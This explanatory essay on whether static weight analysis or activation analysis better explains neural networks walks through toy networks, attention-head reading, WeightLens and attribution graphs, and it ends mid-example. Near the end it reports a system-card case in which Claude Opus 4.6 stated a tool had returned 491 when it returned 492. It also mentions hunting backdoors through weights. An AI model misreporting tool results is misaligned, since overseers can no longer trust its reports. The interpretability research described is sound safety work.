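# Can static weight analysis explain neural network behavior better than activation analysis?

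## Weights, activations and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training algorithm changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and then the weights stay fixed. People design the training procedure but don't choose the final weights, so a network can perform well or misbehave without its makers being able to explain how.

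*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model's internal computations, meaning both its activations and the parameters that produce them, relate to its behavior. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes while it processes a particular input. Static weight analysis draws conclusions from the weights and the network's layout without running it, whereas activation analysis uses values recorded while the network runs on chosen inputs.

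Most existing methods start from activations, as Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues observe in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026). In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues were surprised by how rarely anyone looked at the weights beyond a network's first layer. Whether this focus on activations is sound matters for AI safety, because the behavior of interest may be one that no tester has yet triggered.

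### Inside a forward pass

A network computes in stages called layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they become the next layer's input. Running an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. A forward pass on a different input uses the same weights but produces different activations.

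Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that adds some structure to this picture. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running version of these vectors the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing, and all layers exchange information through it. Each full layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. If h stands for the stream before a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, then

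h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting vectors plus everything that earlier attention and MLP components have added. Researchers can therefore split a result into contributions from individual components. They can also multiply the matrices of two distant layers to get a "virtual weight" between them.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The information a head moves depends on a product of two weight matrices, which anyone can compute from the stored file. Where that information comes from depends on the head's attention pattern. The head's weights contain the rule for computing this pattern, but computing it also requires an input text.

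### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Early interpretability work tried to assign a meaning to each neuron, a single unit in a layer. That often fails because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers now more often look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, and the more strongly the activations point that way, the more strongly the property is present. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. This would explain why one neuron responds to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond this way even where features do not outnumber them.

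A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. When the input is A B C A B, one attention head adds information about each token to the vector of the token after it. A head in a later layer uses this information to find the token that followed the first B, and raises the probability of C. Elhage and colleagues identified this circuit in two-layer transformers without MLPs.

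A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the network uses it. Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component to see how the output changes, which gives evidence about the component's causal role.

The other two are small networks. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, with a penalty that keeps only a few of them active at a time. A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, also using features that are rarely active, so it can replace the layer.

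Transcoders also make the division between weights and activations unusually crisp. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the direct influence of one transcoder feature on a later one as a product:

influence = (activation of the earlier feature on this token) × (fixed connection between the two features)

Only the first factor changes with the input. Researchers train transcoders on activations from some body of text, so the fixed connections in the second factor depend partly on that text and are not pure weight evidence.

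### What each kind of evidence settles

The weights, the architecture and the input together fix every activation. It is a matter of arithmetic. The reverse does not hold, and a network with a single neuron is enough to show it. Take

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

where each input is 0 or 1. The two weights are both 1, and the −1 is a constant that training also sets. The sum exceeds zero only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron is an AND gate.

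| x1 | x2 | The AND gate's output | A plain copy of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. Then only the top and bottom rows occur, and the AND gate and the copy agree on both. Any neuron of the form ReLU(a·x1 + b·x2 + c) produces the same outputs on these rows if a + b + c = 1 and c is not positive. Recording the sum before ReLU acts on it shows that c = −1 and a + b = 2, but doesn't determine a and b separately. For example, a could be 2 and b could be 0, in which case the neuron ignores x2.

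The researcher can do better by choosing inputs instead of waiting for them. Feeding in x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 rules out the copy, and so does setting x2 to zero partway through a run. Activation analysis is limited by the inputs and interventions that researchers think to try. This hardly matters for a gate with two inputs, but it is a serious limitation for a language model because nobody can list all possible texts.

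Even the full table doesn't determine the weights. ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3) gives the same four outputs as the original gate and differs only on in-between values. At x1 = x2 = 0.7, for example, the original yields 0.4 and the variant yields 0. Some ambiguities in the weights are harmless, however. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the matrices that interact with a transformer's residual stream doesn't change the model's behavior. A method that can't distinguish the original weights from the rotated ones therefore misses nothing about what the model does.

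The weights are also incomplete, because nothing in them identifies what x1 stands for. The same gate could sound an alarm when there is both smoke and heat, or approve a loan when income and credit history both pass. Voss and colleagues compare weights to a program's compiled instructions. Someone reverse-engineering the program has to work out names for its variables, and a weight between two neurons likewise means little until we know what the neurons represent. The first layer of a vision network is easier to interpret because its weights connect directly to red, green and blue pixel values.

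Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shows how this gap can mislead. Ahmed gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run them. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude correctly found that the weights divided the ten outputs into these two groups. Ahmed then reordered the outputs, which changed only which position stood for which class. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but misnamed the classes, because it named them in the public dataset's usual order. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

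These are mostly single runs with one model, so they do not show how well a better reader might do. But even a better reader could not recover the output order from the weights alone, because the order is a convention that people keep outside the network.

### What "static" has to mean

"Static" must mean that the analyst does not run the network on inputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and record its activations, so without this restriction weight analysis would include activation analysis and be the better method by definition.

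The AND gate shows that this restriction matters. Filling in the table took four small forward passes by hand. Reading the formula is enough to establish, without any forward passes, that for inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, the output is positive exactly when the two inputs add up to more than 1. That conclusion covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of recordings can do. Static analysis is useful to the extent that it yields such conclusions about networks far larger than one neuron.

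Many methods called "weight-based" do not meet the strict definition. WeightLens, one of the two methods in the paper by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, uses the weights to predict which tokens should activate a transcoder feature. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that do, because connections that look strong in the weights are not always strong in context. Gentile and colleagues come closer. They decompose the attention weights of the image encoder in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, without running it on any images. But they name the directions they find by running CLIP's text encoder on a long list of candidate phrases.

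The distinction between weight analysis and activation analysis can also blur when a method starts from the weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains language models to read raw weights, and Ahmed notes that these models simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. A model that simulates a network step by step is effectively running it.

None of this makes the mixed methods worse. But when one of them succeeds, the credit does not go to the weights alone.

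### Four things "explains better" can mean

We can call one kind of explanation better than another only if we know what the explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows why fidelity to the network is not enough. The researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly. On average, each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, most of them incompatible with one another. The usual standards for a good explanation did not single one out, even though the researchers had every weight and could compute every activation. The count fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, so networks that perform more tasks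 may be less ambiguous. However, a larger network trained on handwritten digits still contained thousands of valid circuits in its last layers alone.

One response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to judge explanations by their usefulness, most obviously for predicting what the network will do on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this by how much more accurate people are with the explanation than without it. In the AND example, the weights are clearly more useful for prediction because they determine the output for x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a case missing from the data. On real models, both approaches also have to be more useful than simply observing the model's behavior. The same survey cites a 2026 test by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools for reading activations gave automated investigators no advantage over transcripts of that behavior.

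An explanation may instead be useful because it supports a precise edit, one that changes the target behavior and leaves the rest alone. A wrong explanation can lead to an edit that breaks the gate. Someone who has seen only inputs where x1 and x2 match might conclude that the gate copies x1 and delete the weight on x2 as useless. The gate would then compute ReLU(x1 − 1), which is zero on every input. Even a correct explanation does not guarantee a successful edit. Barez and colleagues note that a mechanism confirmed by intervention may still not give reliable control over the behavior.

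An explanation can be exact without being meaningful to people. "The output is positive when the inputs sum to more than 1" is exact, but useless to a safety auditor who needs an explanation like "the model refuses when the request mentions a weapon and a target." Activations have an advantage over weights here, because people can look at the inputs that produced them.

The remaining test is whether a method is practical on a large model, and both approaches have difficulty here. Cross-layer transcoders, a variety in which each feature can contribute to the output of every later MLP, grow with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a set for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip. Static reading avoids this training but has trouble with scale. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models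 on 42 tasks that involve reading or changing the weights of other networks, from control programs with 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. The strongest systems could read small networks, and even write working control programs, without running anything, but they could not yet repair language models.

The best method for one use is often not the best for another, so calling either method "better" means little without naming the use. For the AND gate, weights are more useful for prediction and editing, while activations are more useful for working out what the gate represents, regardless of the effort each method takes.

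### The same choice in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar choice of evidence, under harder conditions. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system are joined by synapses, often with the number of synapses. It is biology's closest equivalent to a weight file, but it contains less information. Voss and colleagues remark that it shows which connections exist, but not whether each one excites or inhibits, or how strongly. Recordings show what neurons did on a given occasion. If an experimenter activates one neuron and measures the effect on another, the result is a functional connection, which includes the effect of signals traveling by any route but doesn't identify the route. Biologists now have both a complete connectome and extensive recordings for some animals, so they can check directly how much of the activity the wiring predicts.

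## The case for starting from the weights

Neuroscientists have mostly studied activity and rarely the strengths of synapses. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, suspects this is partly because synapse strengths are much harder to measure. People who study artificial networks know every weight exactly, but Sharkey argues that they took most of their concepts and methods from neuroscience, along with its focus on activity.

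Proponents of starting from the weights mainly argue that tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break up the activations of one layer at a time, tend to find features of the activations rather than the features of the model that we want. Features of the activations give the most compact description of the values a layer produces, while features of the model are the pieces that make the network's computation simplest. If we draw each feature as a node and each influence as an arrow, features of the model give a diagram with few arrows and clearly separate parts. The two sets of features could be the same, but that isn't guaranteed.

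### Structure that the network does not use

Activations are transformed data, so they carry patterns from the data whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, x and y, and every point (x, y) in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve. Even if the network treats x and y as unrelated, its activations will trace out a distorted copy of the curve, and an analyst may mistake this for something the network has learned.

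*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a similar problem in language models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to pick out the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, which destroyed the structure of the text. A good score on this common test therefore doesn't show that a feature comes from training. Sparse autoencoders do pick up learned structure, since features became less tied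 to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, while in the random copies they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth.

A tool can also divide the activations in the wrong places. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder with 500 features might assign each feature a short stretch of the curve. The network might use only 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely along a few stretches that matter for later layers. The activations alone don't show which stretches those are.

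Real dictionaries of features are unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers from which training started. Only 30% of the features were shared. Two lists that differ this much can't both be the network's own set of features, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating such a list as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete inventory. This instability is not yet a point in favor of weights, because there is also more than one way to split weights into parts, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) note in *Weights Read and Write Features*.

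As another example, suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use color and shape separately. The network's features are then blue, red, square and circle, and every object activates two of them. But the penalty in a sparse autoencoder favors "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because each object then activates only one feature. Both lists have four entries, so limiting the length of the list doesn't help, and a stronger penalty favors the wrong list even more. The later weights would show which list is right, because a neuron that detects blue gets the same input from a blue square as from a blue circle.

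### Ten neurons that compute x²

The sharpest example concerns by-products of computation. Take a small network with one input, ten hidden neurons and one output, trained to approximate x². For x between 0 and 10, these weights work:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1), …, h10 = ReLU(x − 9)

output = h1 + 2·h2 + 2·h3 + … + 2·h10

At x = 3 the hidden activations are (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at every whole number and at most 0.25 too high in between.

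The hidden layer has ten dimensions, but the output depends on only one direction, given by the output weights (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Moving the activations in any of the nine perpendicular directions doesn't change the output. One of these directions is (2, −1, 0, …, 0). Adding 2 to h1 and subtracting 1 from h2 turns (3, 2, 1) into (5, 1, 1), and the output is still 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Once x is above 1, the reading along this direction is 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which rises with x. To someone who sees only the hidden layer, it looks like a good feature for the size of x, even though it has no effect on the output.

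A better analysis of the hidden activations cannot fix this. If we change the output weights to (1, 0, …, 0), the network returns x instead of x². Every hidden activation stays the same on every input, but a different direction now matters. A method that receives only the hidden activations must give the same answer for both networks, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

The ten output weights are harder to inspect in a realistic layer. Such a layer might have 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with each function spread over ten neurons, so that the average neuron takes part in 20 of them. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional space, these spaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. An autoencoder would probably find many other directions there, and they could look meaningful because the texts that activate them would have something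 in common. The main warning sign would be that these features seem to interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

However, the example proves only that we need to know how later layers use the activations, not that we need the weights to find out. Recordings can supply some of that information. Someone who recorded the output as well as the hidden layer could work out all ten output weights from ten well-chosen inputs. Part of the argument also doesn't apply to transcoders, because they learn to reproduce a layer's output. Proponents of weight analysis accept this and list information from more layers as an alternative remedy. In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai adds that researchers who study activations already tend to count a representation only if it plays a part in the mechanism, which is why they intervene on it. The argument is therefore strong against decomposing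 one layer in isolation but much weaker against activation analysis as a whole.

### Reading attention heads

Attention heads are the easiest parts of a transformer to read from the weights, because two matrix products summarize each head. If a is the vector of the current token and b the vector of an earlier one, then

attention score = aᵀ · W_QK · b

what the head adds if it attends fully to b = W_OV · b

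W_QK is the query-key product and W_OV is the output-value product. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, a and b are the tokens' starting vectors, which are weights too. Elhage and colleagues could therefore turn both products into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

The tables explained some odd mistakes. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key table links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the output-value table links "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay". The second step doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A researcher can find this flaw in the weights even if nobody has seen the model make the mistake.

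With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read through, so Elhage and colleagues looked for ways to summarize them. One is to count positive eigenvalues, which indicate that a head tends to raise the probability of the tokens it attends to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying, though the researchers warn that this is strong evidence, not proof.

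Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to six language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their method, MAPS, checks each head's output-value table against lists of word pairs. If "Paris" is near the top of the row for "France", and the same holds for at least 15% of the other countries and capitals, MAPS labels the head as mapping countries to capitals. The researchers ran the models only to test the labels. When they removed the labeled heads from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero. Removing random heads left accuracy at 95%.

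Some labels matched the heads' actual behavior less closely. For heads in Llama-3.1 8B that map a word to its last letter, the MAPS score correlated with the actual output at 0.67 when the model processed the word alone, and at 0.36 when the surrounding text could influence it. MAPS also finds less in early layers and covers only the output-value half of a head.

The query-key half is harder because, beyond the first layer, it compares vectors that earlier layers have modified, so a table of tokens no longer describes them well. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke these vectors into sparse autoencoder features and used W_QK to compute which pairs of features raise the score. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ended with a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The heads responsible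 gave higher scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Although W_QK is fixed, the features used to interpret it came from activations. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead used covariances to split the query-key space into a few readable parts, some of which represent categories of meaning.

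### Singular vectors in CLIP

A list of word pairs can reveal only the operations that someone thought to include. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, doesn't need a list. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms, each with an input direction u, an output direction v and a strength σ. Each term measures how far the incoming vector points along u, multiplies the result by σ and outputs that amount of v.

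Gentile and colleagues applied this to the output-value matrices in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, which gave 64 terms for each of 64 heads. They described each output direction as a mix of a few phrases. One mix contained "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another contained "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A third contained "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that the direction represents pairs of things.

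The researchers then used these descriptions to edit the model. For Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which some birds appear against the wrong habitat, they deleted the terms whose phrases referred to backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of photographs rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting random terms lowered it to 45.1%. However, an older method that chooses whole heads from their activations reached 68.0%, so the advantage of reading weights was only 2.6 points. A similar edit against nudity and violence had much less effect. Given an unsafe image, CLIP retrieved the matching safe caption 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9% before the edit.

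*Beyond Components* (2025) likewise describes individual singular directions in transformers that carry out recognizable sub-computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in transformers where most weights are zero. One neuron's activations suggested that it simply detected digits, but its nine nonzero input weights included separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. Most weights in these models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary dense models.

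### Describing features with WeightLens

The most direct comparison between the two approaches comes from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, who used weights to describe transcoder features. Their method, WeightLens, computes how strongly each vocabulary token and each feature in earlier layers connects to a given feature, and keeps only the connections that are much stronger than the rest. The tokens it keeps become candidates for the description, along with the tokens of any earlier features it keeps. Finally, it checks each candidate by running the model on that token alone, so it needs no dataset. It also doesn't need a language model to write the descriptions.

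Two features in the language model Gemma-2-2B show why the indirect connections matter. One in layer 18 responds to the word "all", and its strongest token connections are to "all", "All" and "ALL". Another in layer 20 responds to the same word, but its strongest token connections are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It responds to "all" because it has an extremely strong connection to the layer 18 feature.

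The researchers compared WeightLens with two sets of descriptions that language models wrote after seeing texts that strongly activate each feature. One set came from the website Neuronpedia and the other from a method called MaxAct\*. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B that they tested.

| Measure | WeightLens | MaxAct\* | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
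| Clarity: new texts written from the description activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on texts that fit the description | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Purity: the feature is active on little else | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The descriptions from weights are clearer but less complete. A fourth measure was how well a description predicts the feature's effect on the model's output. All three averaged about 0.04 on it, which is close to useless.

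One feature in layer 3 shows why WeightLens's descriptions can be incomplete. The feature is active on Python code for drawing plots and on the word "receptor". WeightLens found "receptor" and a strong connection from an earlier feature for words like "plots", but it dropped "plots" because that word alone doesn't activate the layer 3 feature. Whether a feature responds to a token regardless of context depends mainly on the token's starting vector and the weights, which are fixed, while a response that occurs only in certain contexts also depends on attention, and therefore on the input. WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Where it failed, the activation-based descriptions were also poor.

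For context-dependent features, the same researchers built CircuitLens, which starts from texts that activate the feature. It uses weights and attention patterns together to compute which earlier tokens contributed, hides the other tokens, and groups the texts by circuit. The words that activated one feature in layer 12 had no clear pattern, but the contributing tokens, such as "the", "this" and "former", showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. CircuitLens works best with a large dataset, but weights can partly make up for a small one, where adding the tokens from WeightLens raised clarity in layer 23 from 0.42 to 0.65.

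### Inputs that nobody tried

The same weights apply to every input, so they also cover cases missing from the data, as with the AND gate. In the x² network, recordings reveal all the output weights only if the inputs cover the full range. If x never exceeds 5, the last five neurons are always zero, so the recordings can't reveal their output weights. Changing the last one from 2 to −1,000 would ruin the output for x above 9 without changing any of these recordings, but someone reading the weights would see the change at once.

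In language models, as *Weight Oracles* points out, such gaps can conceal behavior. This is why weights appeal to people looking for backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears. Milder evidence suggests that recordings miss things even when nobody is hiding them. Earlier researchers had run GPT-2 on particular tasks and found heads that copy names or supply capitals. Elhelo and Geva found all of those heads from the weights, plus 25 previously unreported ones in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium. Some of these may never matter in practice, because an output-value matrix shows what a head would do with a token but not whether the head ever attends to it.

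Proponents of weight analysis concede that most people study activations for good reasons, mainly that weights have far more dimensions. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs produces 4,096 numbers per token from almost 17 million weights. Researchers must also work out what those weights refer to. Multiplying weight matrices together to simplify the analysis can hide real connections. *Visualizing Weights* gives an example from a vision network, where some neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. A given earlier neuron either excites or inhibits them, depending on which side the fine texture is on. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the earlier neuron appears to have no influence.

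In June 2025 Sharkey, who favors splitting weights directly into mechanisms, admitted that the available methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to show that they were useful. By September 2026 Cao and colleagues had applied such a method to Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, but they tied each piece of the weights to features found in the activations.

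## The case for starting from the activations

The x² network and the blue squares come from Chughtai and Bushnaq's *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research. Several readers replied in defense of activations. One doubted that people study activations only because weights have so many dimensions, and argued that safety depends on what a computation is about. Suppose a classifier separates A from B. Someone could know all its weights and still not know whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

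### Meaning comes from the inputs

The same reply adds that the same weights could be safe on one kind of input and unsafe on another. For example, a network that recommends drug doses might be safe for adults and dangerous for infants. The weights may contain hints about the network's subject, since a network that performs well has to reflect its training data to some extent. But training preserves only what helps with the task. Claude misnamed the classes in Ahmed's test, which is consistent with this.

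Strictly speaking, this is an argument for looking at inputs. Activations are as hard to interpret as weights without the inputs that produced them. Activation analysis has the advantage because it pairs activations with inputs. A researcher can read the texts that most activate a feature, notice that they all concern Texas, and label the feature accordingly. Static analysis has to get such labels from somewhere else, as MAPS did with its lists of word pairs.

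Labels that come from example texts can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how language models add two numbers below 100, a task small enough to check on all 10,000 problems. One feature detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9, but from example texts alone, they had taken it to represent sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the nuances of refusal.

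Another reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq was that a feature can be useful even if the network divides things up differently. If a researcher finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", adding up the effects of the two should give the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same argument could defend raw neurons, which also contain all the information, but in inconvenient pieces. Working out how the pieces fit together would still require looking at later layers. They agreed, however, that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they used "may" in their title.

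### Which connections matter on real inputs

Activations also show which of the many possible interactions take place. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. On average, only 235 features are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt involves roughly 2,350 active features and fewer than 3 million pairs. Many of the remaining pairs are connected in the weights, sometimes strongly, but never affect the output because the two features are never active together.

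That makes the analysis far more manageable, at the familiar cost of missing whatever matters only on untried inputs.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one output token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the basic approach, which Ameisen and colleagues extended to cross-layer transcoders.

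They start by training a cross-layer transcoder as a substitute for the MLP layers, with a penalty for using many features at once.

In an 18-layer test model, swapping in the substitute left the most likely next token unchanged on only 50% of the prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. So the researchers run the original model on the prompt they want to explain and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one. They also copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from this run and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute matches the original exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only on that input.

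Once these parts are fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times its connection to the later one, much as in Golimblevskaia and colleagues' formula.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.6 to the same feature. They contribute 2 and 1.8 to its input. If an error term adds 0.2, the total is 4, and the two features account for all but 0.2 of it. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. The connections come from the weights, with the attention patterns determining how much passes between tokens, so even this method relies heavily on weights.

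A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the features and arrows that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

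### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital, or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The shorter one connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

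The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains why this test is meaningful evidence. The features belong to the substitute, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model. If the substitute misrepresented the computation, its predictions about the original model's answer would tend to be wrong. Effects on other features are weaker evidence because the intervention procedure guarantees some of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

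Someone reading only the weights might have found both routes from Dallas to Austin, but they couldn't have said how much each contributed to this answer, since that depends on the activations and attention patterns.

### A misreported tool result

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs in safety testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool answered a math problem with 492. The correct answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

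The graph suggested instead that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question. When it wrote its report, attention to the tool's result favored 492, but attention to the earlier computation favored 491 and had a stronger influence. Still, features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had written the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive but had then represented its statement as misleading.

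Correcting the suspicion that the model was lying required tracing the connections between active features, not just listing the features. Static analysis could not have settled the matter, because the explanation depends on a number the model computed during that conversation. But the graph explains only one transcript, so it doesn't show how often the model misreports tools for this reason.

### What the graphs leave out

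Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing. When the method works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing that picture takes longer.

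Attention is a common reason these graphs fail. When Haiku was asked to choose the year World War II ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph left out that step because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The later method of Kamath and colleagues addresses this gap.

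Error terms can also hide the computation. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, Haiku refused. But the graph showed almost nothing except error terms on the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Sometimes the cause of a model's output is an inactive feature. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people and facts switch them off. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph includes only active features. The researchers found this circuit by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

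These gaps limit the method's usefulness for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss an important dangerous computation, so finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### One prompt at a time

An explanation of one prompt may not carry over to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger transcoders tended to be even more specific.

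*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that features found from one prompt can fail to explain how a model handles similar prompts. Goodfire examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that favor end years later than the start year, for any start year. Goodfire built its graph from the 1711 prompt, then tested the features it found on other start years. The most influential feature favored large numbers, with a cutoff near 12 that did not move with the start year. Taken alone, it could favor 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature was active only for start years from 1706 to 1714.

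Goodfire found features that were clearly about larger numbers, including one that responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But someone who had studied only the 1711 prompt could easily have mistaken a set of special cases for the general rule.

### When the substitute takes a different route

A transcoder can also produce the right output in the wrong way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. The network handles every number separately:

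|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

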